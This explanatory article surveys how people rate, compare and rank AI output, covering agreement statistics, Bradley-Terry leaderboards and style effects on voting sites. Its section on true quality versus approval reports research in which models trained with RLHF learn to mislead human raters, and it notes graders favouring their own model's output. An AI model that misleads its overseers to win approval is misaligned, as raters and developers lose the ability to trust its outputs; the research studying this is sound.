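# How people judge AI-generated output and choose among options

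## What are people asked to judge, and in what form?

Judging AI-generated output means scoring, comparing or checking what an AI system has produced, and often choosing among options, which are different outputs for the same request. A rater is anyone who judges output, whether a paid worker, a volunteer, or the user who made the request. AI companies use raters' judgments to train their models, and researchers use them to find out which system is better. Ordinary users also judge output throughout the day without writing their judgments down. Many of the methods come from machine translation, where researchers were collecting human scores for competing systems years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

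### One request, four drafts

Suppose a user asks for a short summary of a research paper, gets four drafts and keeps one. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) set up a similar situation in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, using their own paper, which no model could have seen in training. Five leading models from spring 2026 each wrote an abstract, and the researchers checked every claim against the paper's text. The abstracts all read like competent academic prose, but each contained at least one error.

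Four of the drafts, for example, misreported the paper. GPT-5.4's draft named Claude as the model closest to human writers, but in the paper it is GPT. Claude Opus 4.6's draft misnamed a statistic and counted eight linguistic measures instead of seven. Gemini 3.1 Pro's draft misnamed a fact-checking tool and reversed one finding. Qwen3.5's draft gave one tool a range of "0.08 to 0.13", which appears nowhere in the paper.

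A user who picks one of these judges three things at once: quality (whether the draft serves its purpose), style (how it reads or looks), and correctness (whether it is true or, for a program, whether it works). The Qwen draft is short and smooth and covers what the researchers did and found. For someone deciding whether to read the paper, it wins on quality and style but fails on correctness. A draft that made only true statements about the datasets and left out the findings would be correct but nearly useless to that reader.

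The three also depend on each other, because how much an error hurts quality varies with what the user does next. A misnamed statistic does that same reader no harm, but a colleague who copies GPT's ranking of models into a slide has a real problem.

Asking raters to judge each quality separately can change the result. In their main study, Liu and colleagues had raters score six summaries of the same source, one by a human and five by models, on four scales from 1 to 5. Human summaries led on informativeness and faithfulness by 0.17 to 0.51 points but trailed GPT and Claude on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25. These small gaps run in opposite directions, and a single overall score would blend them. The researchers suspect this is why earlier studies, which asked only which summary raters preferred, found that models did as well as people.

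That may be right, but their data don't settle it. The same raters also ranked the summaries overall, and there too the human summary beat each model in 66% to 90% of cases. They did the ranking after filling in all four scales, which may have made them think more about content. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech, used the opposite order, which can also affect the answers. Raters gave an overall preference first, and the interface locked it before showing six questions about particular qualities, so as to catch their immediate reaction before they could rationalize it.

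### Five forms of judgment

The user with four drafts could express a verdict in any of these ways.

| Form | What the user does with the four drafts |
|---|---|
| Absolute rating | Gives each draft its own score, say 4 out of 5 |
| Pairwise comparison | Looks at two drafts side by side and picks the better one, or calls a tie |
| Ranking | Puts all four in order |
| Marking of errors | Highlights "0.08 to 0.13" and labels it a major factual error |
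| Accept or reject | Decides whether a draft is good enough to send |

**Absolute ratings** show how good each output is, which a ranking does not. Four drafts can be ranked the same way whether all are excellent or all are worthless, but scores distinguish these cases if raters mean the same thing by a number. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) therefore ties its 0–100 scale for translations to the work still needed: 65 to 80 means light proofreading, and 45 to 60 means substantial revision. Scores can also cluster at the top of the scale, where they can't separate good from very good. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people rated answers by Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, on a seven-point scale. They placed roughly 80% of the answers above the middle and often gave the full 7.

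**Pairwise comparison** works better for fine differences and for requests where people have no scale in mind, such as Bansal and colleagues' example of a poem about roses and a lake in Shakespearean style. Raters may also indicate how much better the preferred output is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, still being updated) describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without ties.

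A comparison doesn't show how good either answer is. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. In any pair of the four drafts above, the better draft still contains an error. The speech study partly addressed this by adding "both good" and "both bad" as options. Another remedy is to ask for separate judgments, as in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), where reviewers compared two texts once for following the instructions and once for the quality of the writing.

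Ratings and comparisons can lead to different winners. Bansal and colleagues tested both on 500 pairs of answers and found that the verdicts differed for 58% of them. Because "equal" counted as a verdict, this figure includes minor disagreements, such as when two answers each scored 5 but one was then slightly preferred. The inconsistent pairs were also the ones whose answers people saw as close. But some of the disagreement seems to come from the form itself. Raters gave denser answers higher marks when scoring them alone, and favoured accuracy when they saw two answers together. If that holds generally, the choice of form alone affects how much weight raters give to style and correctness.

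Zouhar and colleagues tried a mixture, showing several translations on one screen and collecting a separate score for each. Professional translators needed 77.8 seconds per segment with one translation on screen and 53.7 with three, and the average difference between two translators' scores for the same output fell from 20 points to 17. They also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, so they may have saved some of that time by reading less carefully. All ten translation sources, including the human translator, scored higher with three on screen, and the human translator rose from fifth place to third. The test covered only 38 documents, so chance may explain some of the change in ranking, but a translation's "absolute" score evidently depends on what is shown beside it.

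**Ranking** takes little effort per comparison, since one ordering of six summaries gives fifteen pairwise results. But it doesn't show how much the outputs differ in quality. Liu and colleagues did not allow ties in their overall ranking, so two nearly identical summaries can end up one rank apart, and so can a good one and a terrible one. Ranking also requires keeping several outputs in mind. Six annotators in the translation study named the largest number they could handle at once, and none named more than four.

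**Marking errors** is designed to separate correctness from style. In the scheme used for *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators highlight the faulty words and label each error as a problem of accuracy or of fluency and style. They mark it as major if it changes the meaning and minor if it leaves the meaning mostly intact. Researchers can then add the errors up into a score. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), translation research usually counts one point for a minor error and five for a major one, so lower scores are better. Five clumsy phrases therefore count as much as one reversed meaning, which not every user would accept. A text with no errors gets a perfect score even if it is dull.

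The more serious weakness is that an unmarked passage may be correct or may contain an error the annotator missed. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked the same summaries, and their highlights overlapped at about 0.28 to 0.34 on a scale where 1 means identical marks. When they also had to agree on the type of error, the overlap fell to between 0.11 and 0.20. The errors found also depend heavily on the annotator's skill. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that highly skilled professional translators found 90% of the errors marked by the annotators of a standard evaluation campaign, while those annotators had found only 21% of the errors the professionals marked. Some of the additional errors could reflect stricter taste rather than better detection. Omissions are also harder to mark because the output contains nothing to highlight, so annotators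 have to mark the missing passage in the source instead.

**Accept-or-reject judgments** are closest to the decision users face, and they have the advantage that they can be clearly right or wrong. To score them, researchers need a reference label, a verdict treated as correct, which they get from tests, experts or longer checking. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), students saw a programming problem and a generated program, and had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct. They chose one of five confidence levels, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

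An "accept" verdict often means only that the rater found no faults. It doesn't show how many faults the output has, how serious they are, or how hard the rater looked. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked 500 summaries that an existing dataset listed as factually consistent. A language model proposed possible errors, the researchers reviewed them, and 128 of the 500 summaries turned out to contain errors.

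### Who does the judging

An industry of paid workers rates AI output for training. Lambert describes AI companies agreeing on long instructions with a vendor, whose workers then deliver comparisons in weekly batches. A small contract runs for about six weeks and costs around $500,000, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. The workers may be judging answers to requests that somebody else wrote. Lambert, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, lists whether they should as an open question. People who judge answers to their own requests may reward agreement with their opinions, but an outsider can only guess what the asker needed.

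On public voting sites, the person who writes the request also judges the answers. Visitors to Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) type a request and see answers from two models. They then vote for one or call a tie, using their own idea of what makes an answer better.

Expert grading costs more per verdict, and researchers often use it to check cheaper raters. Liu and colleagues had five specialists with doctorates score 20 samples each, then used those scores to screen online workers. Of 787 candidates, 167 passed.

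Everyday use must produce far more judgments than all of these, but they are mostly unrecorded. Among the exceptions, chat services collect thumbs up and thumbs down, and the image generator Midjourney returns several pictures per request and uses the user's pick in training. Lambert reproduces a pair of answers that ChatGPT once offered him, so close in content that OpenAI would have learned very little from his choice. Selection can also be a large part of the creative work. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams in the AI Song Contest generated large amounts of material and chose from it afterwards. Everyday users know their purpose better than any paid rater does, but they have less reason to spend ten minutes checking.

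### How judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system to produce outputs that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. Developers start with a language model that can already follow requests. They collect human judgments of its answers, usually pairwise comparisons, and use them to train a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like the answer. To convert comparisons into numbers, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives each competing answer a strength score. They then adjust the language model step by step so that its answers earn higher numbers from the reward model. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model saves money, because training needs a great many scores and human ones are expensive.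 Developers can repeat the cycle with new comparisons of the improved model's answers.

Much of what raters express is lost before training. Developers often reduce a preference given on an eight-step scale to a record of which response won, and Bansal and colleagues discarded every tie because their training method could not learn from ties. According to Lambert, RLHF mainly shapes style and other subtle preferences. For mathematics and code, developers now add a separate training stage that rewards answers a program can verify.

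Whether ratings or comparisons appear to train the better reward model can depend on which of the two people use to evaluate the results. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of several Alpaca answers. When people evaluated the picks by comparison, the comparison-trained model led unaided Alpaca by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model led it by 5.3. When people evaluated by rating, the leads were 4 and 5 points, respectively.

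### True quality, approval and predicted approval

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse. True quality is what the user or developer actually wants from the output. Human approval is the verdict that raters give with limited time and attention. Predicted approval is the reward model's estimate of that verdict. In the summary case, the invented range lowers true quality, but a user who has not read the paper will probably approve of the draft anyway. A reward model trained on many such choices will then give similar drafts high scores.

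Their programming experiment measures all three for programs written by a small 2024 model. True quality meant passing all the tests that came with a problem, 34 on average. Human approval was the students' ten-minute verdict. In a pilot study, the students had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program, so the researchers defined predicted approval as passing the two easiest tests. Predicted approval correlated with the human verdicts at 0.59, better than true quality did (0.49) and almost as well as one human's verdicts did with another's (0.63).

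If a reward model gives a high score to an output that people dislike, anyone who looks at the output can reject it. But if people approve of an output that is wrong, nobody involved has a reason to object, and more human feedback of the same kind won't help.

True quality can't be measured directly. Tests can miss bugs, and the experts who supply reference labels are also raters, though they know more and have no time limit. This is mostly a practical problem for correctness, because there is a right answer that longer checking can get closer to. It is less clear what the right answer would be for style, since it's hard to say what readers could be getting wrong if they still prefer one phrasing after taking all the time they want.

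## How far do people agree, and how are their votes turned into scores?

When two raters pick different answers from the same pair, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. Agreement statistics measure how often raters disagree, but not why, and the usual methods for turning votes into scores treat the disagreement as random.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Two people who agree on 70 of 100 pairs have a raw agreement of 70%. Two people who tossed coins would still agree on about 50 pairs, and two people who both tended to pick the same side would agree on more than that.

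Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater picks each option. If both pick the first option half the time, they agree by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of pairs, so a raw agreement of 70% gives a kappa of 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. If both pick the first option 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and the same 70% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.02 / 0.32, or about 0.06.

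In the lopsided case, the raters both choose the first option for 65 pairs, both choose the second for 5, and split on the other 30. So when one of them picks the second option, the other agrees only a quarter of the time. Agreement on the rare answer can also be low when people accept or reject outputs that are nearly all acceptable. But kappa can be too low in these cases, because if only a handful of outputs are bad, a few mistakes on those push it towards zero even when the raters are careful. It therefore helps to see both kappa and the raw agreement rate.

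### Agreement rates in practice

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare work by AI models with work by other people in their profession. For Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, experts judged answers to finance and law questions against a list of criteria. For *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) recruited native speakers of ten Indian languages to judge answers from 30 models, including GPT-4o. Three people judged each item, so the researchers used Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far more than two raters agree beyond what chance would produce.

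| Study | What raters judged | Raters | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of professional work is better | Professionals in the same occupation | 70.8%, with half credit when only one rater calls a tie |
| Scale AI | Finance and law answers against set criteria | Experts in finance and law | 79.6% |
| Watts and colleagues | Which of two answers is better | Native speakers | κ = 0.54 |
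| Watts and colleagues | Ratings of a single answer | Native speakers | κ = 0.49 |

The percentages and the kappas are not comparable. Scale AI's 79.6% would be a kappa of about 0.59 if answers met half the criteria, but 0.36 if they met 80%. The percentage is higher than GDPval's, perhaps because people agree more easily on a narrow criterion than on an overall verdict. The experts still disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion in about one judgment in five, even though a separate group of experts had endorsed the criteria as clear and valid 93.9% of the time.

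Most raters in Watts and colleagues' study found comparing answers easier than rating them, because they didn't have to examine every aspect of an answer. The slightly higher kappa for comparisons is consistent with this. Raters may well agree less about today's models, because answers are harder to tell apart when they are all good.

### GDPval: professionals compare finished work

OpenAI built GDPval to measure how well models do paid professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their jobs in 44 occupations. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans among the work to be produced. A human expert completed each task.

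For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which they ranked. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task and model. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a review took 109 minutes on average, compared with 404 minutes for doing the task. They estimated that a professional who checked a GPT-5 draft, and did the task themselves if the draft wasn't good enough, would finish only 1.12 times as fast as one who never used the model.

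The comparisons were only partly blind. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but left the content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Graders with an opinion of a particular company could therefore sometimes guess whose work they were grading.

To measure agreement, the researchers gave each verdict a number: 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two graders' numbers, so a tie paired with a preference for either side counts as half agreement. Graders who chose at random among the three verdicts would score 56%, so 70.8% agreement is less impressive than it looks.

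Lopsided results also raise the agreement rate. Work by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, beat the human's only 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked its work at random in 12.5% of cases would agree 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models, and their explanation is that graders can more easily tell these models' work from the human's and rarely prefer it. But some of the extra agreement would appear even if the graders had no skill. The researchers considered kappa less suited to ordered verdicts (loss, tie, win), although weighted versions of kappa exist for such scales.

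They also asked other professionals to rate GPT-5's work on tasks it had lost. In 23% of these ratings, the professional thought the model's work was better than the human's. The most common verdict was that it was usable but weaker, and about 29% of the time it was rated bad or catastrophic. A count of wins and losses records all of these cases as losses.

OpenAI also developed an automated grader from GPT-5. After the researchers excluded 12 tasks it couldn't grade reliably, it agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points below the experts' agreement with one another. It agreed with them less on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which the researchers connect to earlier evidence that models favour their own output. The average therefore overstates the grader's agreement with experts on the models OpenAI has most reason to test, and the researchers still recommend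 human grading.

When GDPval came out in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result, with 47.6% of its work beating or matching the human's. Briefly's *OpenAI says its new GPT 5.2 set a 'new state-of-the-art score'* reports that OpenAI later claimed GPT-5.2 could outperform professionals on these tasks. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

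OpenAI now has an internal successor to GDPval, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on this test, but gives neither model's score. Because the tasks differ, we can't tell from this gain how often the newest model would beat a professional on the original ones.

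### The Bradley-Terry model

GDPval compares every model with the same human work, so a win rate is enough to rank them. Public voting sites pair models with different opponents, and a 60% win rate is less impressive against weak models than against strong ones. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for this by estimating the strengths of all the models together. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the method for Showdown, a ranking built from votes in a chat application whose users occasionally see two answers side by side.

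If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two equally strong options each have a 50% chance of winning. Rearranging the formula gives the difference in strength as the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. If A wins 70 of 100 comparisons, the difference is ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

Public leaderboards usually convert strengths into Elo points, a scale from chess on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Multiplying a difference in strength by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, converts it to Elo points, so a difference of 0.85 is about 147 points. A hundred votes give only a rough estimate of that difference. With 70 wins, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from roughly 60% to 78%, which corresponds to a lead of about 73 to 222 points.

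With many models, a computer searches for the set of strengths that makes all the recorded votes most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so Scale AI fixed Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000 points. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeatedly drew votes at random from the collected ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the scores each time (a method called bootstrapping). A model's rank depends only on the competitors that beat it by more than this uncertainty, so several models can share a rank.

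A leaderboard can make small differences between models look large. In September 2025, GPT-5 Chat led Showdown with 1,113 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 1,094, and o4-mini came last with 993. These scores include style control, an adjustment for length, formatting and loading time. On the usual Elo scale, GPT-5 Chat's 19-point lead means that, other things being equal, it would win about 53% of comparisons with Claude Opus 4.1. It would win about two-thirds of comparisons with o4-mini.

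Ties count as half a win for each side, so 60 wins, 20 ties and 20 losses produce the same log-odds, 0.85, as 70 wins and 30 losses. Showdown lets users choose between "both good" and "both bad", but the ranking counts either one as a tie and so ignores what the choice shows about absolute quality.

### Do the model's assumptions hold?

Bradley-Terry assumes that a single scale of quality explains the votes. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 84% of the time. That will be wrong if, say, A beats B because it is better at code, while B beats C because it writes more pleasantly.

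Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how features of an answer and of the model behind it affected the answer's chance of winning, and how those effects varied with the request. Voters liked complex language in answers about mathematics and code but mostly disliked it in practical advice. Models with high scores on coding tests did better on technical requests and worse on writing and casual conversation.

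The Showdown data suggest the same thing. Versions of Claude that used extra computation to reason before answering beat the ordinary versions on harder requests but had little advantage on easy ones. Most requests were easy, so the reasoning versions had no overall lead. Coding made up 12.4% of requests, and a site with more programmers could rank the models differently even if its voters were equally honest. An overall score is best understood as an average over one particular mix of requests.

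Bradley-Terry also can't represent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each of these wins happens 60% of the time, its best fit gives all three models the same strength and predicts 50% for every matchup. Cycles can arise even when every voter is consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

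Cycles can only happen if voters differ in what they like, and Caoui finds that they do, mainly over readability, length, tone and formatting. His paper is a preliminary draft, and he infers these tastes from votes with a statistical model instead of asking people. His result shows that cycles are possible, but not how common they are. They seem most likely among models of similar ability, where taste has the most influence on the outcome.

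If voters differ, the ranking also depends on who votes. Of Showdown's users, 58% are between 18 and 34, and 89% have a college degree. People with fewer than 20 comparisons each supplied 95% of the votes, so no small group of enthusiasts dominates. But the published margins of error come from resampling the existing votes, so they only cover chance in that sample and don't show how the ranking would change if more retired people, for example, had voted.

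### Majority voting

A simpler way to deal with disagreement is to ask several people the same question and keep the most common verdict. Watts and colleagues did this with three raters per comparison and recorded a tie if all three gave different answers.

For questions with a right answer, taking a majority vote can work very well. Suppose five raters are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least three of them are right, which makes the majority right, is about 90% (26% for exactly three, 40% for four and 24% for all five).

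In a Google DeepMind fact-checking study, the combined judgments of about five raters were only 80.6% accurate. Five independent raters deciding by majority vote would reach that accuracy if each were right about 68% of the time. Raters who are more accurate than that on average could also produce this result if they make mistakes on the same items.

Suppose that 70% of claims are easy and each rater gets these right 90% of the time. The other 30% are hard, and each rater gets them right only 40% of the time, perhaps because a false claim sounds more plausible than the truth. The average is still 75%. A majority of five gets 99% of the easy claims right but only 32% of the hard ones, or 79% overall. Adding more raters eventually lowers accuracy. With hundreds of them, the majority would be right on nearly every easy claim and wrong on nearly every hard one, for a total of about 70%, which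 is lower than a single rater's average.

Raters often have ordinary reasons to make the same mistake, such as finding the same misleading web page or trusting the same confident sentence. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, students mostly relied on a few simple tests. If five students all forget to try an empty list, they will all approve a program that fails on one. A sixth student with the same habits adds little, but one who checks differently might catch the bug.

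On questions of taste, a majority vote shows only which option more people prefer. If 60% of readers prefer draft A to draft B, a larger panel will identify A as the favourite more reliably, but 40% of readers will still prefer B.

### Is disagreement noise or taste?

Many methods treat disagreement as noise, which arises when raters misread, get tired or use the scale differently. On this view, the remedy is clearer instructions, better screening and more votes to average. There is good evidence for some of this. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, ratings and comparisons contradicted each other mostly when people saw the two answers as close. Zouhar and colleagues found that translators' scores for the same text were closer together when the screen showed three translations instead of one, and the layout is unlikely to have changed the translators' taste.

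The alternative view is that people often disagree because they want different things, so averaging their votes loses information. Two models can have the same Bradley-Terry score because nobody can tell them apart, or because half the voters strongly prefer the first and half strongly prefer the second. In the second case, most people would be better off choosing for themselves than taking whichever model the developer offers.

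Caoui's results support this view, since his model allows for random variation in votes and still finds differences in taste. He also points out that after releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o because many users still preferred its style, even though GPT-5 was more capable. Inattention during a comparison can't explain a preference that lasts for weeks of use.

Professional work is judged on both appearance and accuracy. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 did better at following instructions and getting calculations right. Two graders could notice the same strengths and faults in two slide decks and still disagree on which one to send to a client.

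Showing people the same pair twice can help separate noise from taste. If disagreement is mostly noise, raters should contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other. Watts and colleagues repeated a tenth of their comparisons with the two answers swapped, and the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time. This suggests that careless clicking was not the main cause of disagreement. However, the figure may describe majority verdicts, which are steadier than those of single raters.

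Records of who the raters are provide another test, because random mistakes shouldn't correlate with age, language or profession. Watts and colleagues matched raters to answers by native language. Raters agreed less when comparing pairs of answers to questions about local culture (κ = 0.50) than to questions about health and finance (0.57). One cultural question was why, in Telugu tradition, a woman's parents pay for the birth of her first child. People from different families or regions may well want different answers, or they may know different things about the custom. The researchers collected no other details about their raters, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

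Showdown records its users' continent, age, education and language, which would allow separate rankings for each group. If one group consistently prefers a model that another group ranks low, more votes won't remove the difference. Such a difference can come from taste or from skill in judging. Expert and lay readers of fiction, for example, may disagree because they enjoy different things, or because the experts notice faults that the others miss.

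## How much do length, formatting and tone sway the verdict?

Visitors to sites where people vote on AI answers can see that one answer is longer, or has headings and bold text, before reading either. If they favour such answers, a model can rise in the ranking without its answers being more useful. The sites' operators therefore estimate how strongly style correlates with votes and adjust their rankings for it, a method they call style control.

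### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

LMSYS, the research group that started Arena in 2023, introduced style control there in *Does style matter?* (2024). The researchers counted the tokens (words or parts of words), headers, lists and bold passages in every answer. Models write the last three in Markdown, a notation that chat windows display as formatting.

For each feature, they compared the two answers with this formula:

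relative difference = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

They divided the difference in length by the two answers' combined length because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. The result is 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. They then rescaled each feature so that one unit equals one standard deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies across comparisons.

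The ordinary Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the strengths a and b. With style control it becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Each z is the rescaled difference in one feature, and each γ is a coefficient that measures how strongly that feature is associated with votes. A computer estimates the coefficients and the strengths together. If a model always writes long answers and always wins, we can't tell from its votes alone whether it won because of length or substance. The estimate for length comes mostly from comparisons where the length gap is unusual for that pair of models.

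The formula suits length better than formatting. An answer with one header and an answer with ten both score 1 against an answer with none, so these coefficients won't show whether voters like a few headers but dislike a page full of them.

### What a length coefficient of 0.238 means

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) repeated the analysis on Arena with extra terms for emoji and tone. The last column below shows how often A would beat an equally strong B if A exceeded B by one standard deviation in the given feature alone.

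| Feature | Coefficient, August 2024 | Coefficient, April 2025 | A's chance of winning (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 55.9% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 50.5% |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 | 50.3% |

For length, the win rate is 1 / (1 + e^−0.238) = 55.9%, or about six more wins in a hundred than an even split. This equals a lead of 41 Elo points, more than twice the gap between the top two models on Scale AI's Showdown in September 2025.

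LMSYS didn't publish the size of a standard deviation, so the coefficient can't be converted into tokens. If a standard deviation were 0.3, for example, a 650-token answer would be one standard deviation longer than a 350-token answer. An 800-token answer would be two standard deviations longer than a 200-token answer and would win about 62% of the time.

Length appears to have a far larger effect in plain win rates. On Showdown, Scale AI found that an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. This is partly because 2,000 tokens is an enormous gap, and partly because plain win rates also include the effects of whatever else the wordier models do well.

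The coefficients depend on what else is in the formula. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, by LMArena, the company that took over the site, reports that the coefficients stayed fairly stable between April and July 2025.

Small coefficients can still move a model many places in the ranking when many competitors have similar scores. In the 2024 analysis, style control lowered GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. On Showdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th when Scale AI adjusted for length.

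OpenAI's o3 rose from 9th to 5th on Scale AI's leaderboard when Scale AI adjusted for Markdown alone. The model often returned plain text, which Scale AI showed voters unchanged. Part of o3's low rank may therefore have come from formatting that a developer could change with one line of instructions.

Showdown users also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects users saw the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that differences it didn't measure could explain the pattern.

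### Cheerful answers win more often

Chen and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rate the tone of each chatbot's replies on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies did better than expected, beating neutral ones 54% of the time. The researchers attributed this to users who had asked to be insulted, with requests such as "Roast me".

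These win rates are also unadjusted, so they reflect every other difference between cheerful and dry models. In the full regression, the largest tone coefficient was −0.043, for negative replies, and emoji had almost no association with votes. Adjusting for style and tone together still lowered Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7. Meta had customized that Llama version to appeal to voters, according to an LMArena statement that the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced.

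### The French votes

Compar:IA is a voting site that the French government opened in October 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 of its votes on French conversations, excluding ties. The main analysis covers 116 models. For each vote, the researchers reconstructed the text the user had seen by then and ignored anything the models wrote later.

The researchers measured formatting, text length, readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. The share of different words in a text falls as the text gets longer, because common words recur. To avoid this, they calculated the share within a moving window of 50 words and averaged the results.

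The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation advantage in each feature raised the odds of winning. All the estimates account for which models wrote the answers. The last column comes from the 127,092 votes for which the researchers had every measurement.

| Feature | Entered alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
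| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

Lists lose most of their apparent appeal when the regression controls for the features that tend to accompany them. The effects of bold text and varied vocabulary were the most consistent across versions of the analysis, while readability added little. In an otherwise even match, the coefficient for vocabulary corresponds to a win rate of about 54%, and the one for bold text to about 53%. Neither is directly comparable with Arena's coefficients, because Zilinskas and colleagues used the absolute difference between two answers rather than the relative difference.

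Length mattered much more when answers were short. Among answers below the median length, a length advantage of one standard deviation raised the odds of winning by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. This would make sense if voters want a complete answer and stop caring about length once they have it.

The association with bold text was also weaker in longer conversations, at 15.8% when users voted after one request and 3.1% when they voted after several. The association with vocabulary hardly changed. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they have seen how a model handles follow-up questions. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different requests or more patience.

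### Are adjusted rankings closer to capability?

If style misleads voters, removing its influence should bring a ranking closer to the results of tests that involve no voting. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against seven such measures using rank correlations, where 1 means that two lists have the same order. The broadest measure was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI calculates from many tests.

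| Measure | Models | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven measures, and adjusting for everything lowered it on six. Chance could explain each difference, and the seven results are not fully independent because many models appear in several of them. Still, adjusting did not help, even though the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

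On the live site in July 2026, style control lifted GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and dropped Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. The comparison with Epoch's index included neither model, so it can't show whether these changes made the ranking more accurate, though they will look like a correction to anyone who already thinks GPT-5.3 is the better model.

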